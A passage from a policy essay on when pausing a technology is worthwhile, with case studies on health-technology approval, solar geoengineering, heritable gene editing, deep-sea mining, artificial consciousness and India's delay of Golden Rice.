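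Small trials with real users fall in between. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between releasing an algorithm at once and testing it in a restricted "sandbox", and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 call for an AI pause was premature, partly because people have learned a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers from continued scaling. That is some evidence for learning by doing, although continued scaling may still have been a bad risk to take, even if it has turned out well so far.

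### "Only in research" and "approval with research"

Health services regularly face this kind of choice. When a health service is unsure about a new treatment, it can fund the treatment for everyone while researchers study it ("approval with research"), or fund it only for patients in a suitable study ("only in research"). The second option is in effect a moratorium on general use with the research built in. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out health economists' rule for when each is appropriate.

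Suppose a treatment seems worth its cost on present evidence, and more research also seems worthwhile. The main question is then whether approval would end the research. It often would, because doctors may think it unethical to withhold an approved treatment from half the patients in a trial, too few patients may enrol, and the manufacturer has little incentive to help test something it can already sell. If the research can continue after approval, it is usually better to approve the treatment and carry on with the research, since today's patients get the treatment in the meantime. If it can't, the health service has to weigh the benefit to today's patients against the value of the evidence to future ones, and should restrict the treatment to research if the evidence is worth more.

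Costs that nobody can recover may justify allowing a treatment only in research, even when approving it more widely wouldn't disrupt the trials. A hospital that buys special equipment can't get its money back if the health service later withdraws the treatment. Many treatments also cost more at first than their immediate health benefits are worth, and take years to make up the difference. Whether these costs matter depends partly on whether patients can wait for the trial results. Patients with a chronic condition often can, but those with an acute one can't, so withholding treatment doesn't preserve the option of treating them later.

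Some evidence, such as evidence of rare side effects, may come only from widespread use. Claxton and colleagues conclude that approval with research can then be right even for a treatment that does not seem worth its cost, if the evidence is valuable enough to outweigh the expected loss. Gans's pessimist similarly starts using a technology in order to learn about it.

*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies its checklist to an operation for complex aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. Surgeons line the weakened artery with a specially shaped graft, which can't be undone. Nobody had run a randomised trial of the operation. But few patients need it, so removing all the uncertainty would be worth only about £11 million in the UK, too little to justify a large and lengthy trial. Most of the uncertainty was about how many patients die from the operation, so a trial with short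 follow-up, or even a good observational study, might be enough. The analysis therefore favoured allowing the operation only in research. A similar calculation for a moratorium would show which measurement could end the moratorium and how much would be worth spending to get it.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a set of proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, most often by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. It could disrupt rainfall and, as UC Santa Cruz (2024) notes, many people worry that it would distract governments from cutting emissions. If a large programme suddenly stopped while emissions were still building up, the planet could warm faster than it would have without one. Solar geoengineering is a hard case for a moratorium because its most serious effects would appear only at a large scale, where stopping might itself be dangerous.

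The best-known attempt to gather evidence outdoors was the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. The Keutsch Group at Harvard planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of particles, probably calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone. The balloon would have flown back through the plume, about a kilometre long, to measure the particles, air chemistry and light scattering. The direct physical risk was negligible. If the team had used sulfate, the most studied material, it would have released less of it than a typical airliner does in a minute of flight.

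The team wanted to correct the computer models, whose limitations might be making geoengineering "look too good". It was not testing whether particles reflect sunlight, which nobody doubts. Sulfate damages the ozone layer and heats the stratosphere. Laboratory work suggested that calcium carbonate would do less of both, but calcium carbonate does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knows how it would react there.

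SCoPEx never released any particles. The team planned a flight in Sweden in June 2021 only to test the equipment, but its independent advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had consulted the public more thoroughly. *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021) reports that the postponement followed objections from an Indigenous peoples' group. The researchers suspended all work in August 2023, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. The halt began as a pause for public consultation and ended as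 a cancellation that had nothing to do with any new finding about the stratosphere.

Some opponents want such stops to apply everywhere. In January 2022 a group of scholars published an open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. It asks governments to ban outdoor experiments, deny public funds and patents for developing the technology, refuse to deploy it, and oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions. The signatories believe that the risks "can never be fully known" and that no existing institution could govern the technology fairly. They name no finding that would change their minds, so they are proposing a ban rather than a moratorium. They would still allow general climate research, so scientists could go on studying volcanic eruptions, which naturally put particles into the stratosphere. But the agreement would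 end learning by doing and much of the research that might replace it.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place "until there is an adequate scientific basis" for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies needed to gather specific data. Supporters of research have proposed something similar. In reply to an email announcing the open letter, VanDeveer's *calling for a Solar Geoengineering Non-use Agreement* (2022), the climate economist Gernot Wagner pointed out that in 2013 Ted Parson and David Keith had suggested a moratorium on deployment that specifically allowed research. Both camps therefore oppose using the technology now, and disagree mainly about whether scientists may run small experiments outdoors.

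The argument for allowing outdoor experiments is that a moratorium that waits for scientific evidence shouldn't forbid scientists to collect it. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) estimates how much they could learn. It was written on behalf of Reflective, an organisation that has drawn up a research plan for the field. Current models disagree by about a factor of two on how much cooling a given amount of sulfur would produce. A first phase of research, with outdoor releases totalling about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide, might reduce that uncertainty by a quarter. A second phase, with a larger, sustained release, might bring the total reduction to two-thirds. An informed decision on whether to begin cooling would take at least ten years and $370 million.

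These figures come from advocates of the research, but they partly support the opponents' reply that small tests reveal little about full-scale use. Three-quarters of the uncertainty about cooling would remain after the first phase, and SCoPEx would have released at most one five-thousandth as much material as that phase. A release too small to affect the climate cannot directly test what geoengineering would do to rainfall or harvests.

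A small test can still bring bad news. If calcium carbonate had turned out to destroy a lot of ozone, that would have been a good reason to drop it, though a reassuring result would have been little evidence about using it across the planet. Waiting is valuable to a government that might otherwise go ahead because bad news could stop it, so even a test that can only rule a material out may be worth having. The signatories of the open letter have much less to gain from such a test, because they think nobody could govern the technology fairly, and no measurement of particles would answer that objection.

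They also argue that research builds momentum towards use. Frank Biermann, who leads the campaign, says that it will "simply delay and derail" climate policy (Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*). In terms of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, they fear that the level can't come back down. Two kilograms of dust soon become undetectable, but funding, careers and expectations might keep pushing the technology forward. If so, part of the expected harm of full-scale use should be counted against even the smallest test, which might then not be worth running however much scientists learned from it.

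The evidence that small tests have this effect is thin. Opponents stopped SCoPEx at its first step, and the field has grown anyway. More than 250 people from six continents attended a summit on climate interventions in Reykjavik in October 2026. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes the new openness to the worsening outlook for limiting warming. If interest is growing for that reason, a ban on experiments may do little to stop it and will leave governments that later consider deployment with worse models.

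Gruener's plan deals with momentum by putting a checkpoint before each larger release. Independent people would judge the evidence against criteria set in advance. If the evidence fell short, researchers would repeat the work or the programme would stop. Reflective proposes some tests of the evidence but leaves the final criteria to others. Opponents have reason to doubt that any result would end the programme until someone specifies one that would.

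## Which future developments could justify waiting?

People who call for a pause usually say what should happen before it ends. Most of these developments fall into five kinds: a finding about how large or likely a harm is, a safeguard that reduces the harm, a way to detect misuse or check compliance, rules and institutions able to manage the technology, and public agreement.

| Waiting for | What would count as arrival | Who could produce it | Whether a pause speeds it up |
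|---|---|---|---|
| A finding about harm | A result above or below a threshold set in advance | Researchers, or people monitoring past use | Only if the research stays legal and someone funds it |
| A safeguard | A protective method that passes a set test | Laboratories and firms | It gives them time, but may remove their commercial reason to build |
| A means of detection | A method that catches a known share of violations | Regulators, technical experts, informants | Possibly, since the pause itself needs policing |
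| Rules and institutions | A law in force and a working authority | Legislatures and governments | Sometimes, if both sides want a deal |
| Public agreement | A vote, or a level of support named in advance | Nobody can produce it to order | It allows time for debate, which may not end in agreement |

Only a finding about the technology is information in the strict sense, because what people learn from it was already true. A safeguard, a detection method or a new regulator changes the situation, and someone has to create it first.

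Such preparations can still justify a pause. In the earlier worked example, using the technology now has an expected value of 40, which takes into account a one-in-five chance of losing 200. Suppose a safeguard would cut that loss to 50. Pausing for one period and then using the technology with the safeguard is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50) = 63, even though nobody has learned whether the technology is dangerous. If the safeguard is ready in time with probability *q*, and people otherwise go ahead without it, the pause is worth 36 + 27*q*, which exceeds 40 only if *q* is above about 15 percent. If the safeguard cost more than 23 to build, the pause would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

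The value of *q* depends mostly on whether somebody has the job of building the safeguard and the money to do it. If nobody has both, *q* is close to zero however long the pause lasts.

### The conditions set in 2015

People have called for nearly all of these developments in the debate over heritable human genome editing, which changes DNA that children inherit. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit on the subject. Its organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". They also said that any use would need regulatory oversight.

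These conditions combine a finding, public agreement and a set of institutions, and all must be met. The organisers set no date but wanted people to revisit the question regularly. They deliberately avoided the word "moratorium". David Baltimore, who chaired the summit, explains in Science News Explores' *Some scientists ask for ban on the gene editing of babies* that people associate it with very firm rules. The statement effectively described a moratorium, since it asked for a stop and left the final decision open.

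In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed a third child, and the scientist spent three years in prison. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*, some people took the births to show that embryo editing is safe, because nobody has reported problems in the twins. This is very weak evidence, because even if a procedure harmed half of all children, two children would both escape harm a quarter of the time.

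### Safety questions that research can answer

An international commission has turned much of the safety condition into tests that a laboratory could pass or fail. Its report, the National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), asks for a study of a "significant cohort" of edited human embryos. The embryos should carry the intended change and no other at the same site, and have about as many new variants elsewhere as comparable unedited embryos. They should have no more errors in chromosome number than embryos from ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Editing should not have made them mosaic, with a change in some cells but not others.

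The commission also limited which couples could use embryo editing first. The disease would have to be serious and caused by a single gene, and the couple would have to be unable, or very unlikely, to produce an unaffected embryo. A couple would count as very unlikely if no more than 25 percent of their embryos were expected to be free of the disease and they had already had at least one failed cycle of IVF with genetic testing. The commission did not say how many edited embryos the cohort should include, so people could still disagree about whether there is enough evidence.

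Mosaicism is the hardest of the tests. Clinicians can remove and check a few cells from an embryo, but Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that a sample cannot confirm that every cell is correct, and that examining every cell would destroy the embryo. If a tenth of the cells were unedited and evenly mixed with the rest, a biopsy of five cells would miss them 59 percent of the time. If the unedited cells formed the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might fail.

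Researchers can partly get around this by taking apart some embryos to learn about the method. If they examined every cell of 300 edited embryos and found no mosaic ones, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 percent. Deciding whether 1 percent is low enough would still require a judgement about acceptable risk. People who object to destroying embryos would oppose the experiment.

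In a Columbia University study made public in June 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli used base editing, which swaps individual DNA letters without cutting both strands, on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Scientific American reports that the edited embryos had no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities and few small unwanted changes. But they survived only when the researchers delivered the editing machinery as a protein, and stopped developing when it was delivered as RNA. Most were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edits, and the team thinks that preventing this would require editing within 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation.

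These are partial answers to the commission's questions, and researchers obtained them without starting a pregnancy. Such research can therefore continue while clinical use is paused, but the pause does not fund it. For three decades the US Congress has barred federal funding, with narrow exceptions, for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Zimmer (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's work, which includes looking for ways to avoid mosaicism. This support makes the awaited finding more likely, but the company may have a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Anyone who defends a pause as a wait for safety evidence therefore has good reason to want independent funding.

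Some of the developments that could justify waiting are safeguards rather than findings. Scientists might edit stem cells in a dish, discard the faulty ones, and grow eggs or sperm from the rest. The commission noted that this would remove the problem of mosaicism, but the technique was not available for clinical use. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026) describes an argument by the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan that emerging molecular ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional objection to heritable changes. A dependable way to reverse edits would strengthen the case for approving the technology and then monitoring for harm. But researchers would have to show that it worked in a living person or that person's descendants, not only in the laboratory.

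More funding for laboratory work also cannot remove all the uncertainty because, as the commission accepted, safety and efficacy "could only be fully determined through human use". A reasonable exit condition would require strong preclinical evidence and then careful follow-up of the first children. Requiring proof that an edit is safe over several generations would turn the moratorium into a ban, because nobody could obtain that proof without first creating those generations.

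### Rules and checks that someone has to build

In 2019, after the birth of the gene-edited twins, Lander, Charpentier and their colleagues called for a moratorium. Much of what they wanted its initial five years to produce was institutional. WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that after that period, a country considering a particular use would give public notice and then allow time, perhaps two years, for international discussion. It would also have to justify the use openly and establish that its people broadly supported it.

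The proposed five-year moratorium would have ended in March 2024. Governments never formally adopted it, but clinical use remained illegal or unauthorised in much of the world, so there was time to build a governance framework. In 2021 the World Health Organization published a plan that included registries of trials, a confidential way to report malpractice, and a promise to review progress after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* finds that no review had appeared by the end of 2025. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) had already said that governance frameworks for responsible use were "not in place".

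The position in late 2026 is much the same. According to Wits University, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on it in its 2024 guidelines, but withdrew the section the next year after objections from scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates. The council has started to consult again. In October the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still asking for standards backed by credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)).

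This history suggests that a pause in practice, however long, is not enough to create institutions. A formal moratorium might still have worked, because an agreed deadline might have pushed governments to act. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of technology policy, said at the time in the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* that the moratorium must come with funding for public deliberation and for research into the social, ethical and economic effects of editing. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist, added there that societies had invested heavily in the science but done far too little to build ways to debate it.

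Detection is also difficult because editing an embryo takes roughly the equipment of a fertility clinic and a molecular biology laboratory, so inspectors have no conspicuous facility to look for. They depend largely on people who know about the work. At least half a dozen scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans or results before the announcement, and *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* reports that they kept the secret at his request. The 2019 group asked scientists to pledge to report unsanctioned work, but Lluis Montoliu, a Spanish researcher, pointed out that none of those who had known about He's work was among the signatories.

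A reporting office with legal protection for informants would be a more convincing sign of progress than a pledge, and a government could set one up within a year or two. It would be useful both during the pause and after it, because other countries can condemn only the violations they find out about. Lander said that no one could legally drag a country to jail, and that enforcement would come from "international opprobrium".

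### Disagreements that facts would not settle

Two people disagree about facts if they expect a technology to have different consequences, and about values if they would still reach different conclusions after agreeing on every consequence. A simple test is to ask each of them what they would do if the technology turned out to be perfectly safe.

Many people would object to heritable editing even if it were reliable. Participants in South Africa's national dialogue in October 2026 raised unequal access, eugenic misuse and the implications for people living with genetic conditions, all of which would still need attention. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, supported the 2019 call and asked in the Los Angeles Times (2019), "Are we going to cross the line toward redesigning ourselves?" The South African legal scholar Donrich Thaldar would treat the practice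 as part of a constitutionally protected freedom to reproduce, so the state would have to justify any restriction. Even a perfect biopsy would not resolve whether the line Collins describes exists or how much weight reproductive freedom deserves.

Some objections combine a question of fact, such as whether only rich parents would get access, with a value judgment, such as how much inequality would be a reason to forbid a treatment. Stuart Newman, a biologist, opposed the 2019 moratorium because he considered it settled science that nobody can predictably engineer an embryo. New experiments could in principle count against that claim. The campaign group Stop Designer Babies wanted a permanent ban, arguing that there is no medical need for the technology. For someone who holds both views, a moratorium has little informational value, and it is more honest to call for a ban, as the campaigners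 did.

Research may therefore never satisfy the 2015 condition of "broad societal consensus". The organisers did not say how large a majority would count, in which countries, or who would measure it. Some supporters of common standards for embryo editing called instead for "broad scientific consensus", which might be reached sooner. The Hastings Center objected to this change. Scientists' training does not give them special authority over what kinds of children people should create. *A Reset for Bioethics* (2025), written by the organisers of a summit that year, similarly rejects a "science-and-technology first approach".

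If a moratorium lasts until there is consensus, and consensus means that almost everyone agrees, it amounts to a ban. A vote would be a more practical test. In 2015 Britain's House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, in which a child inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person. The vote settled whether to allow the technique, even though opponents did not change their minds. A pause for debate before such a vote can be reasonable, as long as its defenders describe the vote as a decision and don't promise that waiting will reveal the right one.

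### Ten more years

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. According to ISCT (2025), they did so because evidence that it is safe is lacking, it would be useful in only a few cases while other therapies advance, and there is no ethical consensus.

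The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) names no result that would end the moratorium early or require an extension. It proposes strengthening legal prohibitions, withholding academic and financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and restricting access to equipment and materials. These measures would make the moratorium more effective but wouldn't produce any of the missing evidence. Unfortunately, the announcement doesn't mention the 2020 commission's tests, which the societies could have used as the condition for ending the moratorium.

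The ten-year term has a stronger justification than the one in the announcement. Bruce Levine, a gene therapy researcher who spoke for the call, said that the field lacks the tools to make germline editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". If he is right, a moratorium that ended only when the technology was safe would also last at least ten years. But a date is harder to dispute than a technical standard, and companies have begun to dispute the standard. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the three bodies' position in response to commercial efforts and to claims that "the technology is ready".

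During a moratorium, people might also learn how much medical need there is for heritable editing. Treatments that edit a patient's blood or other non-reproductive cells are improving, and if they come to cure most of the diseases in question, the case for heritable editing will be weaker. But this would affect the case for only some uses, and it would not satisfy parents who want to prevent a disease from occurring at all.

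The earliest end date of 2035 may not hold. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), Smith and Tim Hunt, head of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, again argue against any use "for at least the next 10 years", which moves that date to 2036. They also want the moratorium to last until robust governance frameworks exist and society reaches a consensus. The moratorium is hard to distinguish from a ban if its term restarts whenever supporters restate it, since no one has defined the consensus it requires.

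### The critics' case

Most of the scientists who opposed the 2019 moratorium agreed that nobody should create edited children yet. The geneticist Helen O'Neill thought a moratorium was redundant because many countries already banned the practice, and worried that it could reduce research funding. Jin-Soo Kim, also a geneticist, thought that investigating and punishing He Jiankui would deter others more effectively. Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop CRISPR, feared that a moratorium would drive people into hiding. Baltimore objected that the science moves too fast for firm statements about what to forbid and for how long.

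Critics are only partly right that a moratorium would have been redundant. About 30 countries had prohibitions in 2019, but many others did not. Lander conceded that something like a moratorium existed, but insisted that countries still had to agree on what should come next. O'Neill's worry about funding is reasonable, although the proposal explicitly protected laboratory research. Baltimore's objection is stronger against a ten-year term alone than against conditions that regulators review as evidence comes in.

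George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium should last and who would decide when to lift it. The National Academies responded by setting up the commission that reported in 2020. In the *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), their presidents promised "specific criteria and standards" but did not endorse a moratorium. Researchers can learn from such criteria what evidence to produce, but the criteria cover only part of the problem. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society called the commission's mandate "flawed from the start" because it focused on technical safety and left aside whether anyone should use the technology.

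Doudna proposed strict regulation that "precludes use" until scientific, ethical and societal issues are resolved. BioEdge quotes her as preferring this to a moratorium, which she considered indefinite and without a path to responsible use. But her proposal is just as indefinite unless someone says what would resolve an ethical issue. The disagreement was partly about the word "moratorium", as Lander complained, and Daley's questions apply whether or not the policy is called one.

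### Deep-sea mining: how much science is sufficient?

Mining companies want to collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor, several kilometres down. In 2021 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature voted for a moratorium until, among other things, the risks are "comprehensively understood" and effective protection of the marine environment is possible. Hundreds of marine experts have also signed a statement asking for a pause until there is "sufficient and robust scientific information" to decide whether mining can avoid significant damage.

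Both demands require a real finding, and much is still unknown. Diva Amon and colleagues concluded in *Assessment of scientific gaps related to the effective environmental management of deep-seabed mining* (2022) that public knowledge of very few topics was comprehensive enough to support decisions. But neither demand sets a threshold, and scientists could not announce on a particular day that they comprehensively understood an ecosystem.

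*Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track*, published by Daniel Jones and colleagues in 2025, reports on a strip of the Pacific seabed that a test machine disturbed in 1979. After 44 years, the tracks were still visible and some larger animals remained scarce, but others had begun to come back. Opponents of mining can cite the lasting damage, and supporters can cite the recovery. Without a threshold, neither side has to accept that the result counts against it, even when the study is good.

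A usable condition might state how far sediment may drift from a mine, or how much of the animal community must return within a set number of decades. Regulators would have to base those numbers partly on value judgments, but research could then show whether mining meets them. Regulators would also need to make sure that evidence keeps being collected, because companies holding exploration contracts must survey the seabed life in their areas and may lose interest in paying for that if mining looks permanently out of reach.

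### Artificial suffering: a date without a test

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. A conscious machine might be able to suffer, and people could make enormous numbers of copies before realising that it could suffer. By his standards that would be a moral catastrophe, and deleting the machines afterwards would not undo the suffering.

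This is a strong case for caution if the danger is real, but researchers have no agreed way to find out whether it is. They study consciousness in humans largely by comparing brain activity with what people report, and a machine trained on human writing can produce similar reports whether or not it feels anything. Theories of consciousness do not settle the question, because they conflict. According to integrated information theory, a conventional digital computer could not be conscious to any significant degree, whatever program it ran, while global workspace theory implies that a program with the right organisation might be conscious.

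Researchers can make progress without building a conscious machine. Supporters of those two theories agreed in advance on experiments with human volunteers, and the results, published in 2025, contradicted some of each theory's predictions. Such work can continue under Metzinger's proposal and may eliminate some theories. It is much less clear that experiments on humans, whose consciousness nobody doubts, could establish what a machine feels.

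Metzinger paired the moratorium with a research programme meant to refine it as evidence and ethical argument improve, and he allowed that it might end before or after 2050. That makes 2050 a date for review, with no guarantee of an answer by then. If the reviewers still have no test that both sides accept, they will have to decide, as they could have in 2021, how great a risk of machine suffering is tolerable.

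## What does waiting cost, and who bears it?

In the worked example, the cost of waiting was a single number, a tenth of all later gains and losses. A real pause has several kinds of cost, and some continue after the pause ends.

Most obviously, waiting deprives people of the technology's benefits. It also prolongs the harm done by the existing alternative. Farmers who are not allowed to plant an eggplant engineered to resist a common pest, for example, have to keep fighting the insect in other ways, usually by spraying. The missed benefit and the continuing harm are often the same loss. A child who goes blind for lack of a vitamin-enriched food has missed a benefit and been harmed by the existing diet, but a fair count includes the child only once. The alternative may also improve during the pause, which makes waiting less harmful.

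A pause can also destroy skills and investment. Researchers find other jobs and firms close their programmes, so a technology may need years to recover. If rebuilding in the worked example took as long as the pause, later values would shrink twice, to 81 percent. Justifying the pause would then require a nearly one in four chance of an answer, instead of one in nine.

Finally, the work may move to countries with less strict rules. In a lecture summarised by Wageningen University, the agricultural economist Justus Wesseler argued that regulatory costs reduce product development, concentrate the industry and push research towards such countries. Concentration would strengthen the corporate control that leads some critics to oppose modified crops. Relocation does more damage than an equal loss of investment, because it also weakens the protection that the pause was supposed to give. It is hard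 to tell how often regulation drives firms away, since a firm may move for other reasons and blame the regulator.

People easily overlook all these losses because they usually can't name anyone the technology would have helped. A patient injured by an approved medicine is a known person with a doctor and perhaps a lawyer. But a shortage of vitamin A kills many children by weakening their resistance to common infections, so a death certificate may mention only measles. Even if researchers can estimate how many of these children a new food would have saved, they can't tell which ones. Going ahead can also harm people nobody can identify. If a new crop slightly raised the rate of a common disease, nobody could tell which patients it had made ill, so a fair comparison has to use estimates for both the harm of waiting and the harm of going ahead.

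### Golden Rice in India

Golden Rice has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but by 2012 no country had approved it for growing.

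The option-value rule is normally used to decide whether to wait, given a possible harm. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) took India's delay of Golden Rice as given and used the rule to work out how much harm the government must have feared for waiting to make sense.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the benefits using a deliberately pessimistic assumption about how well the rice would work. Even so, it would save India about 204,000 disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) annually. DALYs combine years lost to early death with years lived with illness or disability, weighted by severity. They valued each DALY at $500, a low figure, and discounted later years at 3 percent. The benefits over all future years came to $2,784 million, while launching and maintaining the rice would cost about $20 million.

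They then estimated the value of waiting. They assumed that the government saw an even chance that its fears would prove groundless, and expected to find out after ten years on average. If the fears proved groundless, India would approve the rice and receive the benefits late. Otherwise, it would never approve the rice.

| Step in the calculation | Value in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Approving at once, before subtracting any feared harm | $2,764 million |
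| Waiting for the answer | $1,067 million |
| Feared harm that would make the two equal | $1,697 million |

In symbols, let *N* be the net benefit of approving at once, *p* the chance that the fears are groundless, *h* the yearly rate at which an answer arrives (here 0.1), and *r* the discount rate. Waiting is worth *pNh*/(*r* + *h*), so it is the better choice only if the feared harm is greater than

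*N* × [*r* + (1 − *p*)*h*] / (*r* + *h*).

With these numbers, the threshold is 61 percent of *N*, which is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for ten years. That is 85 times what it would have cost to introduce the rice. With a more optimistic estimate of the health benefits, the threshold rises to $11.6 billion, or $1.36 billion a year.

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the lost health separately, by comparing introduction in 2002 with introduction in 2012. India lost at least 1,424,680 DALYs because of the delay, or about 2.04 million if later years count as much as earlier ones. These figures measure what they call "life years", not deaths.

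The $1.7 billion makes most sense as an average over two possibilities, that the feared harm is real and that it is not. Wesseler and Zilberman subtract the whole figure from the value of approving the rice at once, although they give the harm only an even chance of being real. On that reading, the harm would be about $3.4 billion if it happened. A confirmed harm of only $1.7 billion would not be a reason to refuse the rice, because the benefits would still be larger.

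The calculation also does not show that anyone in the Indian government believed in a harm of this size. Wesseler and Zilberman attribute the fears to the power of the rice's opponents, but they deliberately leave the political details out of their model. Officials may delay a decision for reasons that have little to do with expected harm. But anyone who defends the delay as a sensible wait for information would have to name a possible harm of at least this size.

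They also conclude that opponents do best to raise new concerns shortly before a decision, because in their model a dollar of feared harm cancels $1.63 of net benefit when the answer is ten years away on average, and $1.89 when it is two years away. The arithmetic is reasonable, since waiting for an answer that is due soon forgoes little benefit. But it becomes a problem when each answer is followed by a new question. For mathematical convenience, they assume that the expected wait never gets shorter, so a government that has already waited ten years still expects to wait another ten, whereas a real government in that position should start to doubt that the answer is coming.

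### Was the rice ready?

The estimate of lost health assumes that Indian farmers could have planted Golden Rice in 2002. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding grain*, conclude that even in the Philippines, the only country where release was in sight, the new strains "simply are not ready", regardless of Greenpeace's opinion of them. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) received the first seeds in January 2001, in a subspecies grown commercially in the United States. They then had to cross the trait into the types that Philippine farmers plant. More than fourteen years later, their best lines still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the trait.

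The later history gives this some support. Breeders field-tested a version called GR2R from 2011 to 2013, but Philippine regulators eventually approved a different one, GR2E. Regulation can also slow the breeding itself. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that regulators prefer developers to remove the antibiotic-resistance genes used as laboratory markers, which takes substantial time and effort. In *Golden Rice*, a reply to their critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2017) maintained that misguided regulations had led to the loss of millions of healthy life-years. Neither side estimates how much of the delay came from breeding and how much from regulation. The 1.4 million DALYs are therefore better understood as what India lost by not having a working Golden Rice from 2002 than as what it lost through its regulators' caution.

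Stone and Glover also question how much the rice would help. Poor children often have intestinal parasites and eat little fat, and both make it harder for the body to use beta-carotene. By 2016 researchers had tested the rice only on well-nourished people, and a journal had retracted the best-known trial with children, which Wesseler and Zilberman cite, for breaches of ethical procedure. The Philippines had also reduced vitamin A deficiency among children from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008 by other means, such as supplements and fortified foods. But according to IRRI's *Philippines approves Golden Rice for direct use as food and feed*, the rate rose to 20.4 percent in the 2013 survey, which Stone and Glover had expected to show a further fall. The alternatives had helped a great deal, but they had not made the rice unnecessary.

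The more recent delay in the Philippines has a clearer cause. Regulators permitted field trials of the rice in May 2019 and its use as food that December. In July 2021 the country became the first to approve the rice for commercial growing, according to its developer, the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice). The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2022, which referred the case to the Court of Appeals (2024). In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered PhilRice to stop. It gave the same order to the University of the Philippines Los Baños, the developer of the pest-resistant Bt eggplant.

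The appeals court modified its ruling in August 2024 but left the halt in place, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision (Arcalas, *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*, 2024). The justices were still reviewing the case in December 2025, and the order remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to support the two crops had also stopped.

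The court's order against Golden Rice and Bt eggplant is meant to last until the parties have addressed all safety, health and legal issues, and it also covers field testing (Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). It therefore blocks one of the ways to reduce the uncertainty that the court cited. Research cannot provide full certainty about any crop. However, regulators still approve some modified rice. In April 2026 they cleared a different variety, high in iron and zinc, for commercial growing (ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II*, 2026).

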